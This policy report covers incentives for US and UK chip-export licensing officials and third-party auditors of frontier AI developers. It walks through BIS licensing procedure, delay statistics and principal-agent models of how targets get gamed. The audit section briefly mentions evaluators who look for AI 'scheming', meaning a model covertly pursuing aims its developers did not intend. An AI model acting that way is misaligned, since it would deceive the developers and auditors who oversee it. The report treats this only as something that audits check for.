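# Incentives for the officials who license AI chip exports and the auditors who check AI developers

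## Who licenses chip exports and who audits AI developers

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item abroad. The United States controls exports of the most capable AI chips, the processors on which developers train and run large models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides who may ship them and to whom. In an AI audit, an outsider examines an AI developer with access to material the public cannot see, such as unreleased models or internal safety records.

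Licensing chip exports and auditing AI developers are largely separate in daily practice, but both give a small number of people influence over important decisions. A licensing officer, who reviews applications and recommends or records decisions, can delay a shipment worth billions of dollars. An AI auditor, an outside person or organisation that checks a developer's safety and security, can tell a regulator or the public whether the developer's claims are accurate. Expertise and rules shape what these people decide, as does the way employers and clients pay them, time them and judge them.

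### One chip application, day by day

If Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, wants to sell its H200 chip to a Chinese cloud company, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides case by case whether to license the sale. BIS started from a presumption of denial until a rule of January 2026 introduced case-by-case review, as Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reported, and the change leaves more to the reviewers' judgement. Exporters also need licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt from this rule if they meet reporting conditions.

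The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets out its licensing procedure in *Part 750*, a chapter of the export regulations. Within nine calendar days of registering an application in its electronic system, BIS must check that the exporter has classified the chip correctly and request any missing documents. It can then approve the application, announce that it intends to deny it, return it because no licence is necessary, or refer it to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. Those departments are particularly interested in goods under national security controls and in destinations of concern, so they expect to see cases like an H200 order for China.

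Each department has 30 days to recommend approval, with or without conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must give reasons and cite the statute and regulation that support them. If a department misses the deadline, for example because its reviewer is overloaded, the regulations treat it as having no objection to whatever BIS decides.

When the departments disagree, the case climbs a ladder of committees. The time limits on the rungs add up to exactly 90 days.

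| Stage | Who acts | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial review | BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Referral | Defense, Energy and State recommend | 30 | 39 |
| Operating Committee | Its chair, a Commerce civil servant, decides | 14 | 53 |
| Appeal window | Any department that disagrees | 5 | 58 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Political appointees vote | 11 | 69 |
| Appeal window | Any department that disagrees | 5 | 74 |
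| Export Administration Review Board | The Commerce Secretary chairs | 11 | 85 |
| Appeal to the President | The head of a department that disagrees | 5 | 90 |

Mi-Yong Kim chaired the Operating Committee from 2015 to June 2021. She later wrote in *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee*, an article for her law firm, Bass, Berry & Sims, that about 1% of applications traditionally reached the committee and 5% to 10% of its decisions went on to the next committee. She compared the chair to a neutral judge who applies written rules to facts, and left policy disputes to the appointees above. Her figures predate the AI chip controls of October 2022. She also reported that disputes increased whenever new rules left the standard for approval unclear, so probably more than 1% of chip applications reach the committee.

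The 90-day limit comes from Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton issued in December 1995 (Federal Register, 1995). In the relevant section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (GovInfo), Congress expressed only its "sense" that licensing should be consistent with the order, so it is a little strong to call the limit statutory, as people often do.

A firm can wait far longer than 90 days for a decision while every recorded stage stays within its limit, because the clock can stop or restart. It stops while the exporter answers questions or agrees to a delay, while the government checks that the buyer exists and is reliable (a pre-licence check), and while foreign governments give assurances about how the buyer will use the goods. BIS can also close an application without approving or denying it, usually because the application is incomplete or unnecessary. This is called *return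 without action*. If the exporter files again, the filing counts as a new application and the clock restarts from zero.

In practice, licensing also differs from the diagram. Officials at the reviewing departments told GAO, the audit office of Congress, for its report *Export Controls* (2025) that they had at times recommended denial simply to start a dispute, because the dispute process gave them information that BIS's scattered computer systems did not. Anyone who uses licensing records to score officials should therefore know that a recorded "deny" is not always a judgement that the export is dangerous. Defense officials also identified seven licences from which they said BIS had removed conditions that the Operating Committee had agreed. BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five of them and said those conditions were redundant or did not apply to the transaction.

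### One audit, from contract to report

No comparable regulation sets deadlines in days for AI audits. The fullest description of what an audit should involve is a proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026). They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of a leading developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. They write that most outside assessments today fall short of this because the assessors work from public information and public products.

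An audit begins with a contract in which the developer and the auditor agree what the auditor will examine, when it will do so, and what it may publish. These contracts are usually written for each audit, and outsiders rarely see the terms. Brundage and colleagues note that the developer can substantially influence the timing and scope of the audit and what is published.

Proposals differ on how much access auditors should have. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, advises in its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that assessors should receive only the information they need. Brundage and colleagues would give auditors access to model internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance documents and staff, in proportion to the scope of the audit. Developers have secrets to protect, and a leak of model weights would itself be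 a safety failure, but auditors cannot report on anything their contract prevents them from examining.

The auditor can then test the model by rerunning the developer's own evaluations with the same prompts and scoring, especially where the model came out just under a danger threshold. The auditor can also check whether an evaluation measures the right thing, since a quiz about pathogens may measure the ability to build a biological weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. Some assessors bring their own methods. The Frontier Model Forum mentions METR, which has task suites for autonomous AI research, and Apollo Research, which looks for scheming, meaning a model's covert pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. Others attack the model's safeguards as a malicious user would.

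Auditors give their findings to the developer first. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the company get a structured chance to correct factual errors but no influence over the conclusions. Their proposed final report covers scope, level of confidence, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The board, the executives and in some cases a regulator receive the full text, and the public may get a summary or a redacted version. Conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its model, so they also want each report to list the conditions that would make it invalid.

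The word "audit" covers very different amounts of work. A model evaluation tests something narrow about one system, such as whether it can help a novice attack a computer network. An audit of a whole company checks whether the company does what it claims to do. It covers information security, safety decisions and models used only internally, since a model can cause harm without ever being sold. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and say the top two are not yet feasible. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out material deception by the company. Most current work is closer to model evaluations than to company-wide audits, and the Frontier Model Forum expressly leaves broader auditing out of its guidance.

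Auditors also differ in whom they answer to. Private ones, for-profit or not, depend on clients or donors. Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute test models with public money, so they have no fees to lose, but they need ministers to fund them and, where no law compels access, developers to cooperate. A third type, the independent verification organisation (IVO), is a private body that a government licenses or approves to audit or certify developers. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because they doubt that governments alone will have enough expertise, capacity and agility.

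### Targets, caseloads, rewards and errors

A *performance target* is a stated level of a measured result that is used to judge staff or an office. The 90-day limit works as one for BIS. An auditor's target might be a contract requirement to finish the report before a model's planned launch.

*Caseload* means the number of cases per staff member in a given period, adjusted for difficulty where possible. Without the adjustment, a repeat order from a well-known university in an allied country counts the same as a request to send 40,000 chips to an unfamiliar data company. For an auditor, the cases might be models or developers, and checking one safeguard takes less work than reviewing a company's entire security.

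A *revenue-linked reward* is any gain to a person, an office or a government that rises with the money a decision brings in. When President Trump cleared the H200 chip for export to China in December 2025, the plan included a 25% fee for the US government, according to Outlook India. The licensing officer does not receive the fee, so any pressure from it would have to come through superiors. The link is more direct for audit firms, because a satisfied client may hire them again. It is most direct with a *contingent fee*, a payment that depends on the result of the audit.

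*Gaming* means improving the measured number without improving the work it measures. An officer close to a deadline could return a flawed application without action instead of asking the exporter to repair it. The average processing time would look better, but the exporter would wait longer. An auditor who has to complete a set number of tests could choose quick ones that the model is sure to pass. Both examples are hypothetical, but the rules make the first possible. Brundage and colleagues warn of something close to the second, that auditing could become a checkbox exercise.

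Gatekeepers make two kinds of error. *Wrongful approval* is passing something they should stop, such as by licensing a sale to a front for smugglers or giving a clean report on a safeguard that does not work. *Wrongful refusal* is blocking or delaying something harmless. BIS makes this error when it leaves a harmless order waiting for months. An auditor makes it when a faulty test leads it to report a dangerous ability that a model lacks, and the developer postpones a useful product.

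### Which errors come to light

An exporter with a stalled order knows about it at once, has money at stake and knows whom to blame. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports a survey of such firms conducted through three trade associations in early 2026. Only 31 firms gave substantive answers, but more than half of those that answered the question about lost business had lost business or contracts to delays. Several had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials to learn where their applications stood. CSIS cautions that firms with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply, which weakens the survey as a measure of delay. It is still reasonable evidence that firms hurt by delays are easy to find and willing to talk. Nobody could run a similar survey on wrongful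 approvals, because the people a diverted chip may one day harm do not know that they are at risk.

If approving H200 and similar chips was an error, the approvals show how slowly the other error surfaces. From December 2025 to May 2026, BIS approved licences covering 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) took that count from congressional records. Licensing records are normally confidential, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* noted, and the details became public on 19 November 2026 only because the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a special legal power to release them. In *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), the committee stressed that the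 approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies, and that Nvidia had asked to sell through possible smuggling fronts.

Even with the records open, it is hard to tell which decisions were wrong. The Pentagon added some buyers to its list only after BIS had cleared them, Inquisitr reported, and a licence can look worse in hindsight than when it was granted. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the committee in July that very few chips had shipped. Reporters visited the Chinese offices of two firms that worried lawmakers and found them empty, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *The Commerce Department approved sales of AI chips to Chinese military firms*, a second-hand account of *New York Times* reporting. But the chairman spoke only of what it would mean "if" Commerce had approved the firms. Smuggling is even harder to detect. WXXI News'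 *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) gives one lawmaker's account of a closed session on 1 December 2026, in which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to Congress that some American AI chips had reached China in breach of the rules, which he had earlier denied.

Auditing has the same imbalance. A developer sees the findings early and employs experts who can contest any it considers too harsh, but nobody is as well placed to object when the auditor misses a hazard. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that the most dangerous attacks on a model might be discovered only after release, when many more people start probing it. By then, the company may have changed the model so much that nobody can tell whether the audit was at fault.

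The pattern has exceptions. Several firms told CSIS that they had stopped pursuing some sales, and if no one files an application, there is no record of a wrongful refusal. A wrongful approval, once exposed, can also cause far more controversy than any delay. But the controversy comes late, and people who did not make the decision may take the blame. To find hidden errors sooner, an agency needs *back-checks*, which independently repeat a sample of decisions or measurements to see whether the first ones were accurate.

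### Who sets the incentives

Licensing officers face pressure from several levels. Congress votes on BIS's budget and can summon its leaders. After the November disclosures, the White House said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would testify to the Senate Banking Committee, whose chairman also wanted Kessler to appear, according to The Straits Times' *White House says Lutnick to testify about Nvidia exports before Senate committee*. Political leaders, some of them outside BIS, decide what counts as a good decision. *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm Katten, reports that BIS attributes the November 2026 chip rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Managers assign cases and appraise staff. Officers may control less of the outcome than the people who set their targets assume. Several exporters told CSIS that applications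 for China appeared to wait at the last stage for guidance from BIS leadership, and paying officers a bonus for speed would not shorten that wait.

An AI auditor's incentives come first from the client, who usually chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to rehire it. The audit firm passes these incentives on to its staff through salaries, promotions and deadlines. Regulators also influence auditors where a law requires an audit or where they approve the auditors, and they could then reward strictness that a client would not.

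No study appears to have measured how much targets, pay or workload affect the decisions of chip-licensing officers or AI auditors. Such a study would be difficult because licensing files are confidential and audit contracts are private. Even basic data are limited. GAO found that BIS counted the applications it processed, but that its workload figures did not cover how long the work took or how many staff it needed. The closest evidence comes from patent examiners, drug reviewers, tax collectors and pollution auditors, who also approve or block things under time and financial pressure. But in most of those fields, researchers have had far more decisions to study and better ways to identify the wrong ones.

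## Predicting how staff will respond to a reward or target

Without studies of licensing officers or AI auditors, anyone who designs a reward or target for them has to predict its effects. A simple method is to list everything the job involves, mark the parts the scheme measures, and ask what a sensible employee would neglect in order to do more of those parts. Economists have expressed this method mathematically, and some of their results are not obvious.

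### When a scheme measures only part of the job

Around 1990, Americans were arguing over whether schools should pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models jobs like this, in which one person divides limited attention among several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them.

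A licensing officer's job fits that description. An agency can easily count the applications an officer closes, but not how carefully the officer traced the buyer's owners. If the agency rewards closed applications, an hour spent closing them pays more than before, while an hour spent tracing owners still pays nothing, so the officer moves time from tracing to closing. The agency should therefore set the reward lower than the value of a closed application alone would suggest. With the symbols simplified, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward is:

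α = (B₁ − d × B₂) / (1 + r × σ² × k)

Here α is the reward for one more unit of measured work. B₁ is what that unit is worth to the employer, B₂ is what one more unit of unmeasured work is worth, and d is the amount of unmeasured work the employee drops for each additional unit of measured work. The denominator lowers the reward when luck plays a large part in the result. In it, r is the employee's dislike of an uncertain income, σ² is the random error in the measure, and k is how quickly additional measured work becomes burdensome.

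Suppose, with invented numbers and no random error, that an hour spent closing applications is worth $60 to the agency and an hour spent tracing owners is worth $100. If each additional hour of closing takes half an hour from tracing, the best reward is 60 − 0.5 × 100, or $10 an hour. If it takes 36 minutes, the best reward is zero. If it takes more, the formula gives a negative number, which in practice means paying a flat salary. The two tasks can also support each other. If tracing a buyer's owners once makes that buyer's next five applications quicker to close, then d, the tracing time lost per extra hour of closing, is negative and the best reward is above $60 an hour.

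Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a stronger result for jobs that are worth nothing if the employee neglects the unmeasured part. If all the tasks are equally tiring, the best contract is a fixed wage with no reward for the measured part, even for an employee who does not mind risk. People will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and do not care how they divide it between tasks, so they will follow instructions. Any bonus for the measured task would lead them to spend all their time on it, because each hour would earn them more there than on the unmeasured task. Real officers would not respond so completely to a tiny bonus, but a licence review that ignores who the buyer is would be nearly worthless.

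Holmstrom and Milgrom's evidence comes from private firms. Electronics companies were more likely to employ their own sales staff than to use independent agents where they found an individual's sales hard to measure. In fast food, franchisees paid at most 10% of sales in royalties and kept the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit reward for sales or profit. These patterns fit the model's account of which contracts firms choose, but they don't show what happens to the neglected work when a firm chooses badly.

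Besides weakening a reward, an employer can split the job, so that one person does the easily measured tasks for a strong reward and another does the rest for a flatter wage. A licensing agency could judge one team on how fast it checks that applications are complete, and leave the assessment of buyers to a salaried team with no speed target. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that tasks cannot always be separated this way, since a worker may be able to trade attention to detail for speed within a single task. Employers can also restrict what staff do on the side, and in the model those restrictions should be tightest where performance is hardest to measure.

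*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by two properties. Distortion is the gap between what improves the number and what the employer wants, and risk is the extent to which the number moves for reasons outside the employee's control. Average days per application has high distortion, because shallow reviews improve it. A count of approved shipments later found in the wrong hands has less distortion, although an officer could lower it by refusing every application. But it carries far more risk, because such discoveries are rare and depend heavily on luck.

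### One officer and one further check

The numbers in this example are invented to show the calculation, and are not estimates for any agency.

An application has a 2% chance of diversion, where the chips end up with someone the licence does not allow. A further check takes 6 hours and would catch 60% of diversions. Officers earn $40 for each case they close, and a case normally takes 2 hours, so they earn $20 an hour and the check costs them $120 in lost earnings.

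If the officer approves a diversion, it comes to light 5% of the time and then costs the officer $20,000 in pay and prospects. The check saves the officer that money only if the application is a diversion, the check catches it, and it would otherwise have come to light:

0.02 × 0.60 × 0.05 × $20,000 = $12

An officer who cares only about money will not give up $120 to gain $12. The officer breaks even on the check only when the chance of exposure reaches 50%.

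The same check is much more worthwhile for the public. It takes $120 of staff time and stops a diversion in 1.2% of cases, so it is worth doing whenever a diversion causes more than $10,000 of harm. This leaves out the cost of delay to honest exporters, but a government that controls these chips presumably believes that a diversion causes far more than $10,000 of harm.

Changing one number at a time gives the following results.

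| Change to the example | Cost of the check to the officer | Value of the check to the officer |
|---|---|---|
| None | $120 | $12 |
| The check takes 3 hours | $60 | $12 |
| Half of all diversions come to light | $120 | $120 |
| Exposure costs the officer $200,000 | $120 | $120 |
| The application has a 20% chance of diversion | $120 | $120 |
| A salary replaces the payment per case | $0 | $12 |

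A tenfold penalty would work in theory, but few officials have $200,000 to lose. Back-checks could raise the chance of exposure, but it would have to rise far above 5%. The salary removes the cost of the check, so even a weak reason to be careful is enough. As the row with the 20% chance shows, the officer still checks files that look at least ten times as suspicious as the average, but a competent smuggler will submit an average-looking file.

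This can happen even if an agency does not pay by the case. The $40 could stand for a better appraisal, a faster promotion or a manager who stops asking about the backlog. An audit firm on a fixed fee faces a similar choice, because each extra day of testing reduces its profit and a hazard it misses may never be discovered.

### When only approvals bring blame

Now suppose the same officer is paid a salary, gains nothing by closing cases and hears no complaints about delay. Approving an average application without the check has an expected cost to the officer of 0.02 × 0.05 × $20,000, or $20. Approving it after the check still has an expected cost of $8, because the check misses 40% of diversions. Holding the file costs nothing, so the officer holds it. The officer would hold even a file with a one-in-a-million chance of diversion, so better checks would not solve the problem unless they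 caught every diversion.

A modest penalty for delay solves it. Suppose the check costs the officer $5 in tedium. Checking the application and then approving it costs $13 in all, while approving it blind costs $20, so any penalty for delay above $13 makes checking first the officer's best option. The penalty works only because the officer also has something to lose from a bad approval. Otherwise, the officer would approve everything unread.

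The safest choice also depends on the procedure. At BIS, an officer can hold a file or return it without action. At Defense, Energy or State, where a missed deadline counts as no objection, the safe choice is to recommend denial. An auditor who expects blame for missed hazards but not for vagueness can attach so many reservations to a report that it reaches no conclusion.

### Whether cautious or sympathetic staff work harder

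Both calculations assume an officer with no feelings about exporters. In *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, Prendergast (2004) drops that assumption and argues that an agency should often want biased staff, and that the direction of the bias should depend on the job.

In his model, an official decides whether a client gets a benefit. Harder work makes the decision more accurate, but the employer cannot see how hard the official works. An official who cares about the client will work harder if accuracy helps the client, while a hostile official will work harder if it hurts the client. Patients want heart surgery only if they need it, so a hospital should hire sympathetic doctors. Tax cheats want the inspector to know as little as possible, so a tax agency should hire suspicious inspectors. Visa applicants fall in between, because they all want a visa but those in danger at home want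 it more.

Complaints strengthen the case for staff who are suspicious of clients. Clients complain about mistakes that hurt them but not about those that help them. If complaints get the harmful mistakes corrected, clients can benefit from an official who makes mistakes. The case is strongest when clients know what they deserve and the agency can cheaply find out who was right.

A smuggling front probably wants a licence at least as much as an honest exporter does, and exporters have lawyers to contest a refusal. By Prendergast's reasoning, an export agency should therefore prefer officers who lean towards suspicion. For AI audits, the choice depends on what the developer wants. If it wants to discover a dangerous ability before launch, an auditor who wishes it well will search hard. The same reasoning favours a suspicious auditor when the developer needs a certificate whether or not its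 safeguards work. An auditor who does the first job well may therefore be a poor choice for the second.

Licensing differs from Prendergast's model in an important way, because a real licensing officer can often refuse a sound application out of mere suspicion. In the model, the employer can see whatever the official has found out, so suspicion only makes the official investigate harder. The model also assumes that deserving and undeserving clients are equally common and that wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals are equally harmful, whereas most exporters are probably honest. Preferring suspicious officers is therefore safe only if someone examines their refusals as well as their approvals.

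The supporting evidence is fairly thin. Prendergast cites a 1964 survey of social workers in which 83% saw service to clients as important and only 9% said the same of obligations to taxpayers or help for the general public. He also cites mostly ethnographic accounts of police officers as suspicious and isolated from the public. Both fit the theory, but he acknowledges that a job may change people's attitudes rather than attract people who already hold them.

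An agency may also fail to attract the staff it wants. Prendergast finds that if an agency cannot see what applicants believe, it can end up with those who most share its purpose and those who most want to frustrate it, while people with milder views stay away. He expects this where staff have discretion and applicants care strongly about the outcome. Chip licensing seems to meet both conditions, so a licensing office could end up staffed by people who want to stop exports and people who want to lift the controls on them.

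Better pay does not reliably increase effort. It gives existing staff more reason to keep their jobs, but it also attracts applicants who care little about the work, so average effort can fall. Prendergast shows that this can happen but does not show that it usually does.

### Whether professional duty outweighs pay

The invented example leaves out that many officers would do the 6-hour check because it is their job. People who take jobs in export control or AI safety often care about the result. Brehm and Gates, whose 1997 work Prendergast cites, concluded that officials' own preferences affect their behaviour more than anything else does. Prendergast adds, citing Dixit's *Incentives and Organizations in the Public Sector* (2002), that such jobs rarely offer an objective measure that anyone would want to tie to pay. An organisation whose staff share its mission also has less need for strong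 rewards.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model is consistent with this. A fixed wage can be the best contract in the model only because people do some work without a bonus. Problems start when a scheme pays people less for doing their duty. In the invented example, an officer who checks every file spends 8 hours on each case, while a colleague who checks none spends 2. The careful officer closes a quarter as many cases and earns a quarter as much. Some people would accept that for years, even though they would appear in the figures as the worst performers in the office. Others would give up or leave.

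Staff also differ in what motivates them. Canton's *Power of Incentives in Public Organizations When Employees Are Intrinsically Motivated* adds two kinds of employee to the multitask model: those who want to deliver what is best for society and those who respond only to rewards. An agency seldom knows which kind it has hired, so it needs a scheme that gives the second kind a reason to be careful without punishing the first kind for the care they already take.

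Duty also does not settle what an officer should decide. Two conscientious officers could reach opposite decisions on the same file if one feels a duty to national security and the other to the fair treatment of exporters. A strong shared mission can also make an office slow to accept change, which is awkward when the rules on chips change as often as they did in 2026. Professional duty is a good reason to avoid strong rewards for speed or volume, but a weaker reason to ignore the rewards an office already gives through appraisals and promotions.

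### Judging evidence from other kinds of work

Calculations like these can predict the direction of an effect but not its size. To estimate the size, a designer has to use studies of similar work. Three questions help the designer judge how far a finding applies to the officials or auditors.

*Can anyone measure the truth soon after the decision?* A second inspector can often measure the same factory's pollution within days, but a diverted chip may not be discovered for years, if ever. In an AI audit, another team can rerun a test on a model within days if the developer keeps the same version available, but there is no known correct answer for checking a judgement about a company's whole approach to security. Evidence from pollution audits therefore applies better to model tests than to company-wide audits.

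Staff have more reason to be careful when their mistakes will soon come to light. If a reward leads to careless work even in fields where this happens, it will probably do at least as much damage in chip licensing, where mistakes can stay hidden. A finding that the reward does no damage in those fields is less informative, because the reward might still do some in licensing.

*Are there enough cases to compare staff?* In the invented example, an unchecked approval has a 0.1% chance of leading to an exposed diversion. After 200 approvals, an officer who never makes the further check has an 82% chance of a clean record, and one who always makes it has a 92% chance. An agency that rewarded clean records would therefore reward most of its careless staff. A large patent office can compare many examiners over many decisions, but only a few companies develop the most capable AI models, and an auditor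 may examine one or two of them in a year. A bonus formula that works for patent examiners could end up rewarding AI auditors mostly for luck.

*Does the harm fall on someone who can complain?* Prendergast (2003) points out in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* that staff supervised through complaints have a reason to give clients what they ask for even when they should not. In chip licensing, most complaints come from exporters and concern refusals and delays. In drug review, patients injured by an approved drug can complain, while patients who would have benefited from a drug still under review often do not know it. A drug reviewer therefore usually has more to fear from a wrongful approval than a chip-licensing officer does. If a deadline makes even drug reviewers less careful, a similar deadline could have a larger effect on chip licensing.

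## Setting time limits for licence decisions

A government that wants faster licensing usually sets a deadline. It must decide which time counts towards the deadline, which figure to judge the licensing office by, and what happens to an application still undecided when the deadline passes. These choices affect which parts of a review a hurried officer will skimp on.

### When the clock runs

The clock on US export licences can pause and restart, so it can record much less time than the exporter actually waits. In a hypothetical case, an exporter applies on day 0. On day 40 BIS asks who owns the buyer, which pauses the clock until the exporter answers on day 70. On day 85 BIS returns the application without action because a document is missing. The exporter files again on day 95 and gets the licence on day 135. The clock counts 55 days for the first application and 40 for the second, so BIS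 has met the limit both times, although the exporter waited more than four months.

British counting rules can leave out even more waiting time. The Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU), which licenses British exports of military and dual-use goods, ran two computer systems in 2025. The older one, SPIRE, counts working days from submission to closure, except those when the exporter has the application back to supply information. The newer one, LITE, starts counting at the exporter's latest amendment, according to the UK government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026). If an exporter amends an application after nine weeks, LITE therefore doesn't count those nine weeks, including any time the file spent with an official. LITE handled 87% of standard applications that year.

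Pausing the clock is useful because, without pauses, an officer who has a question shortly before the deadline would do better to refuse the application, or approve it unread, than to ask. But the exporter's customer is still waiting during a pause and may buy elsewhere.

An agency can avoid this conflict by measuring two periods for each application. The first is the exporter's whole wait, from first submission to final answer, counting a refiled application as a continuation of the old one. The second is only the time the government had the file. Congress or Parliament can judge the office by the first, and managers can use the second to see where work is delayed. If the gap between the two grows, either exporters are sending worse applications or officers are pausing and returning more applications.

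The rule should also state which days count. The longer of the UK's two targets is 60 working days, or about 84 calendar days, which is close to the American limit. Exporters waited throughout the 43-day government shutdown in late 2025, which slowed reviews at BIS and its partner departments.

### What BIS and the UK have measured

BIS used to have a target for only the first step. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Appendix C*, a list of definitions for its former performance measures, BIS aimed to take no more than nine days to refer 95% of the applications that needed another department's opinion. The executive order on licensing requires BIS to refer all of them in that time. BIS chose 95% based on its past results, reasoning that some delays were beyond its control. A target set this way is realistic, but it allows the office to remain as slow as it already was.

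The target applied to the roughly 85% of applications that needed a referral, but it limited very little of the time a decision could take, because a disputed case can last 90 days. An officer could also meet the target by forwarding a half-checked file and leaving the other departments to find the gaps.

When BIS adopted the nine-day target, it dropped two others, the median time to refer an application and the median time to process one that needed no referral. The U.S. Department of Commerce explained that these "reflected outputs and not outcomes of BIS work". That is a fair criticism of any time target, including the nine-day one, since a fast decision can still be bad. None of the three targets measured how long a referred application took from start to finish.

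The UK publishes targets for the whole process. Its Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU) aims to complete 70% of standard applications within 20 working days and 99% within 60. It missed both targets in 2025.

| Standard applications, 2025 | Target | LITE | SPIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed within 20 working days | 70% | 53% | 51% |
| Completed within 60 working days | 99% | 91% | 72% |
| Median time in working days | None | 19 | 20 |

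Together, the two systems closed about 15,000 applications, and roughly 1,700 of them took more than 60 working days. If ECJU had promised a median of 20 days, it could have reported success on both systems that year, even though more than one application in ten took over 12 weeks.

The total of 15,000 also matches the number of applications that ended for any reason, including 2,865 that needed no licence and 1,226 that were unsuitable, withdrawn by the exporter or stopped by ECJU. ECJU therefore seems to get credit for finishing an application quickly even if it never decides whether the export is safe.

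ECJU introduced the 99% target in 2013 and has met it only in 2014 and 2016. It attributes the 2025 results to more complex cases, such as those involving Russia sanctions and emerging technology, and to the move between computer systems. Both explanations are plausible, but staff who miss a target almost every year have little reason to think that missing it again matters. The 99% target is also the only one of the two that protects the slowest cases.

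### How BIS's average and exporters' complaints can both be right

BIS took an average of 26 days to process an application in fiscal 2021, up from 23 the year before, according to a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The average rose to 38 days in fiscal 2023, according to CSIS, citing BIS's annual report for that year, and to 60 days in 2024 and 62 in 2025, according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. The last two figures cover calendar years, so they are not exactly comparable with the earlier ones. Still, 22 of the 24 days added since fiscal 2023 came before 2025, so on BIS's figures most of the slowdown happened before the Trump administration took office in January of that year. BIS also processed fewer applications, about 30,500 in 2025 compared with 41,446 in fiscal 2021.

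BIS describes 62 days as well below the 90-day limit, but it is more than twice the 30 days mentioned in the Export Control Reform Act. The Act expresses the sense of Congress that BIS should make its best efforts to finish applications "generally" within that time. The U.S. House of Representatives' *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026* (2026), a bill to speed up licensing, cites this provision in its findings.

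Exporters describe much longer waits. In the CSIS survey of early 2026, 56% of firms reported average reviews of more than 180 days, and a third reported at least 300 days. Only 22% reported averages within the 90-day limit. Most of the 31 firms were large, and about two-thirds made semiconductors or related products. CSIS could not verify their answers. It also asked each firm for its average, so a firm with two difficult applications counted as much as a firm with hundreds of easy ones.

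A second survey had similar results. The US-China Business Council, a trade group, questioned companies in July 2026 and also received 31 responses. Zheng reports in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* that two-thirds of the companies had licences pending for at least three months, and 31% had some pending for one to two years. These are shares of companies, not applications, so a company with one delayed application out of fifty would count. The council's members also want easier trade with China. Zheng compares BIS's average for 2025 with its average for 2023 and leaves out 2024, which makes the slowdown look more recent than it was.

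The surveys are consistent with BIS's average, because BIS calculates it from finished applications, while many of the exporters' complaints concern pending ones. Suppose exporters file 100 applications. BIS closes 80 easy ones in 20 days each and leaves 20 hard ones open. Its average is 20 days, even though the firms that filed the other 20 complain about delays. If BIS then closes those 20 after 300 days each, the average for all 100 rises to 76 days.

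| Measure | 20 hard cases still open | Hard cases closed at 300 days |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time of closed cases | 20 days | 76 days |
| Median time of closed cases | 20 days | 20 days |
| Share of closed cases decided within 90 days | 100% | 80% |
| Share of all cases filed that were decided within 90 days | 80% | 80% |

An office judged by its mean processing time looks worse when it clears its backlog, so its managers have a reason to leave old cases open. The median is the same whether the hard cases take 300 days or never finish. Only the measure in the last row shows the problem while the cases are still open and does not penalise BIS for closing them. To calculate it, an agency must wait until 90 days after the last application in a group arrived, then count every application in the group, open or closed.

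An application still open after day 90 lowers the share of applications decided within 90 days, but leaving it until day 300 doesn't lower that share any further. An agency therefore also needs to publish how many cases are open and how old they are. The main text of BIS's report for 2025 gives neither a median nor a backlog, so readers can't tell from it how much of the gap comes from open cases and how much from which firms chose to answer.

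BIS's mean processing time can also change when the mix of applications changes. The chip rule of November 2026 also sets a new licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026) and will probably bring in more applications. If many of the new ones are routine, the mean could fall while exporters with Chinese customers wait as long as before.

### Ways to game a clock

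The simplest way to game an average review time is to do the easy cases first. Some evidence suggests that difficult cases wait longer at BIS. In the CSIS survey, firms that named China as a primary market reported a median review time of 210 days, compared with 135 for the others. The groups were small, with only 20 firms in the first and seven in the second. The longer waits may come from the policy hold that some exporters suspect, or the China cases may be harder. Nobody has shown that BIS officers arrange their work to protect the average.

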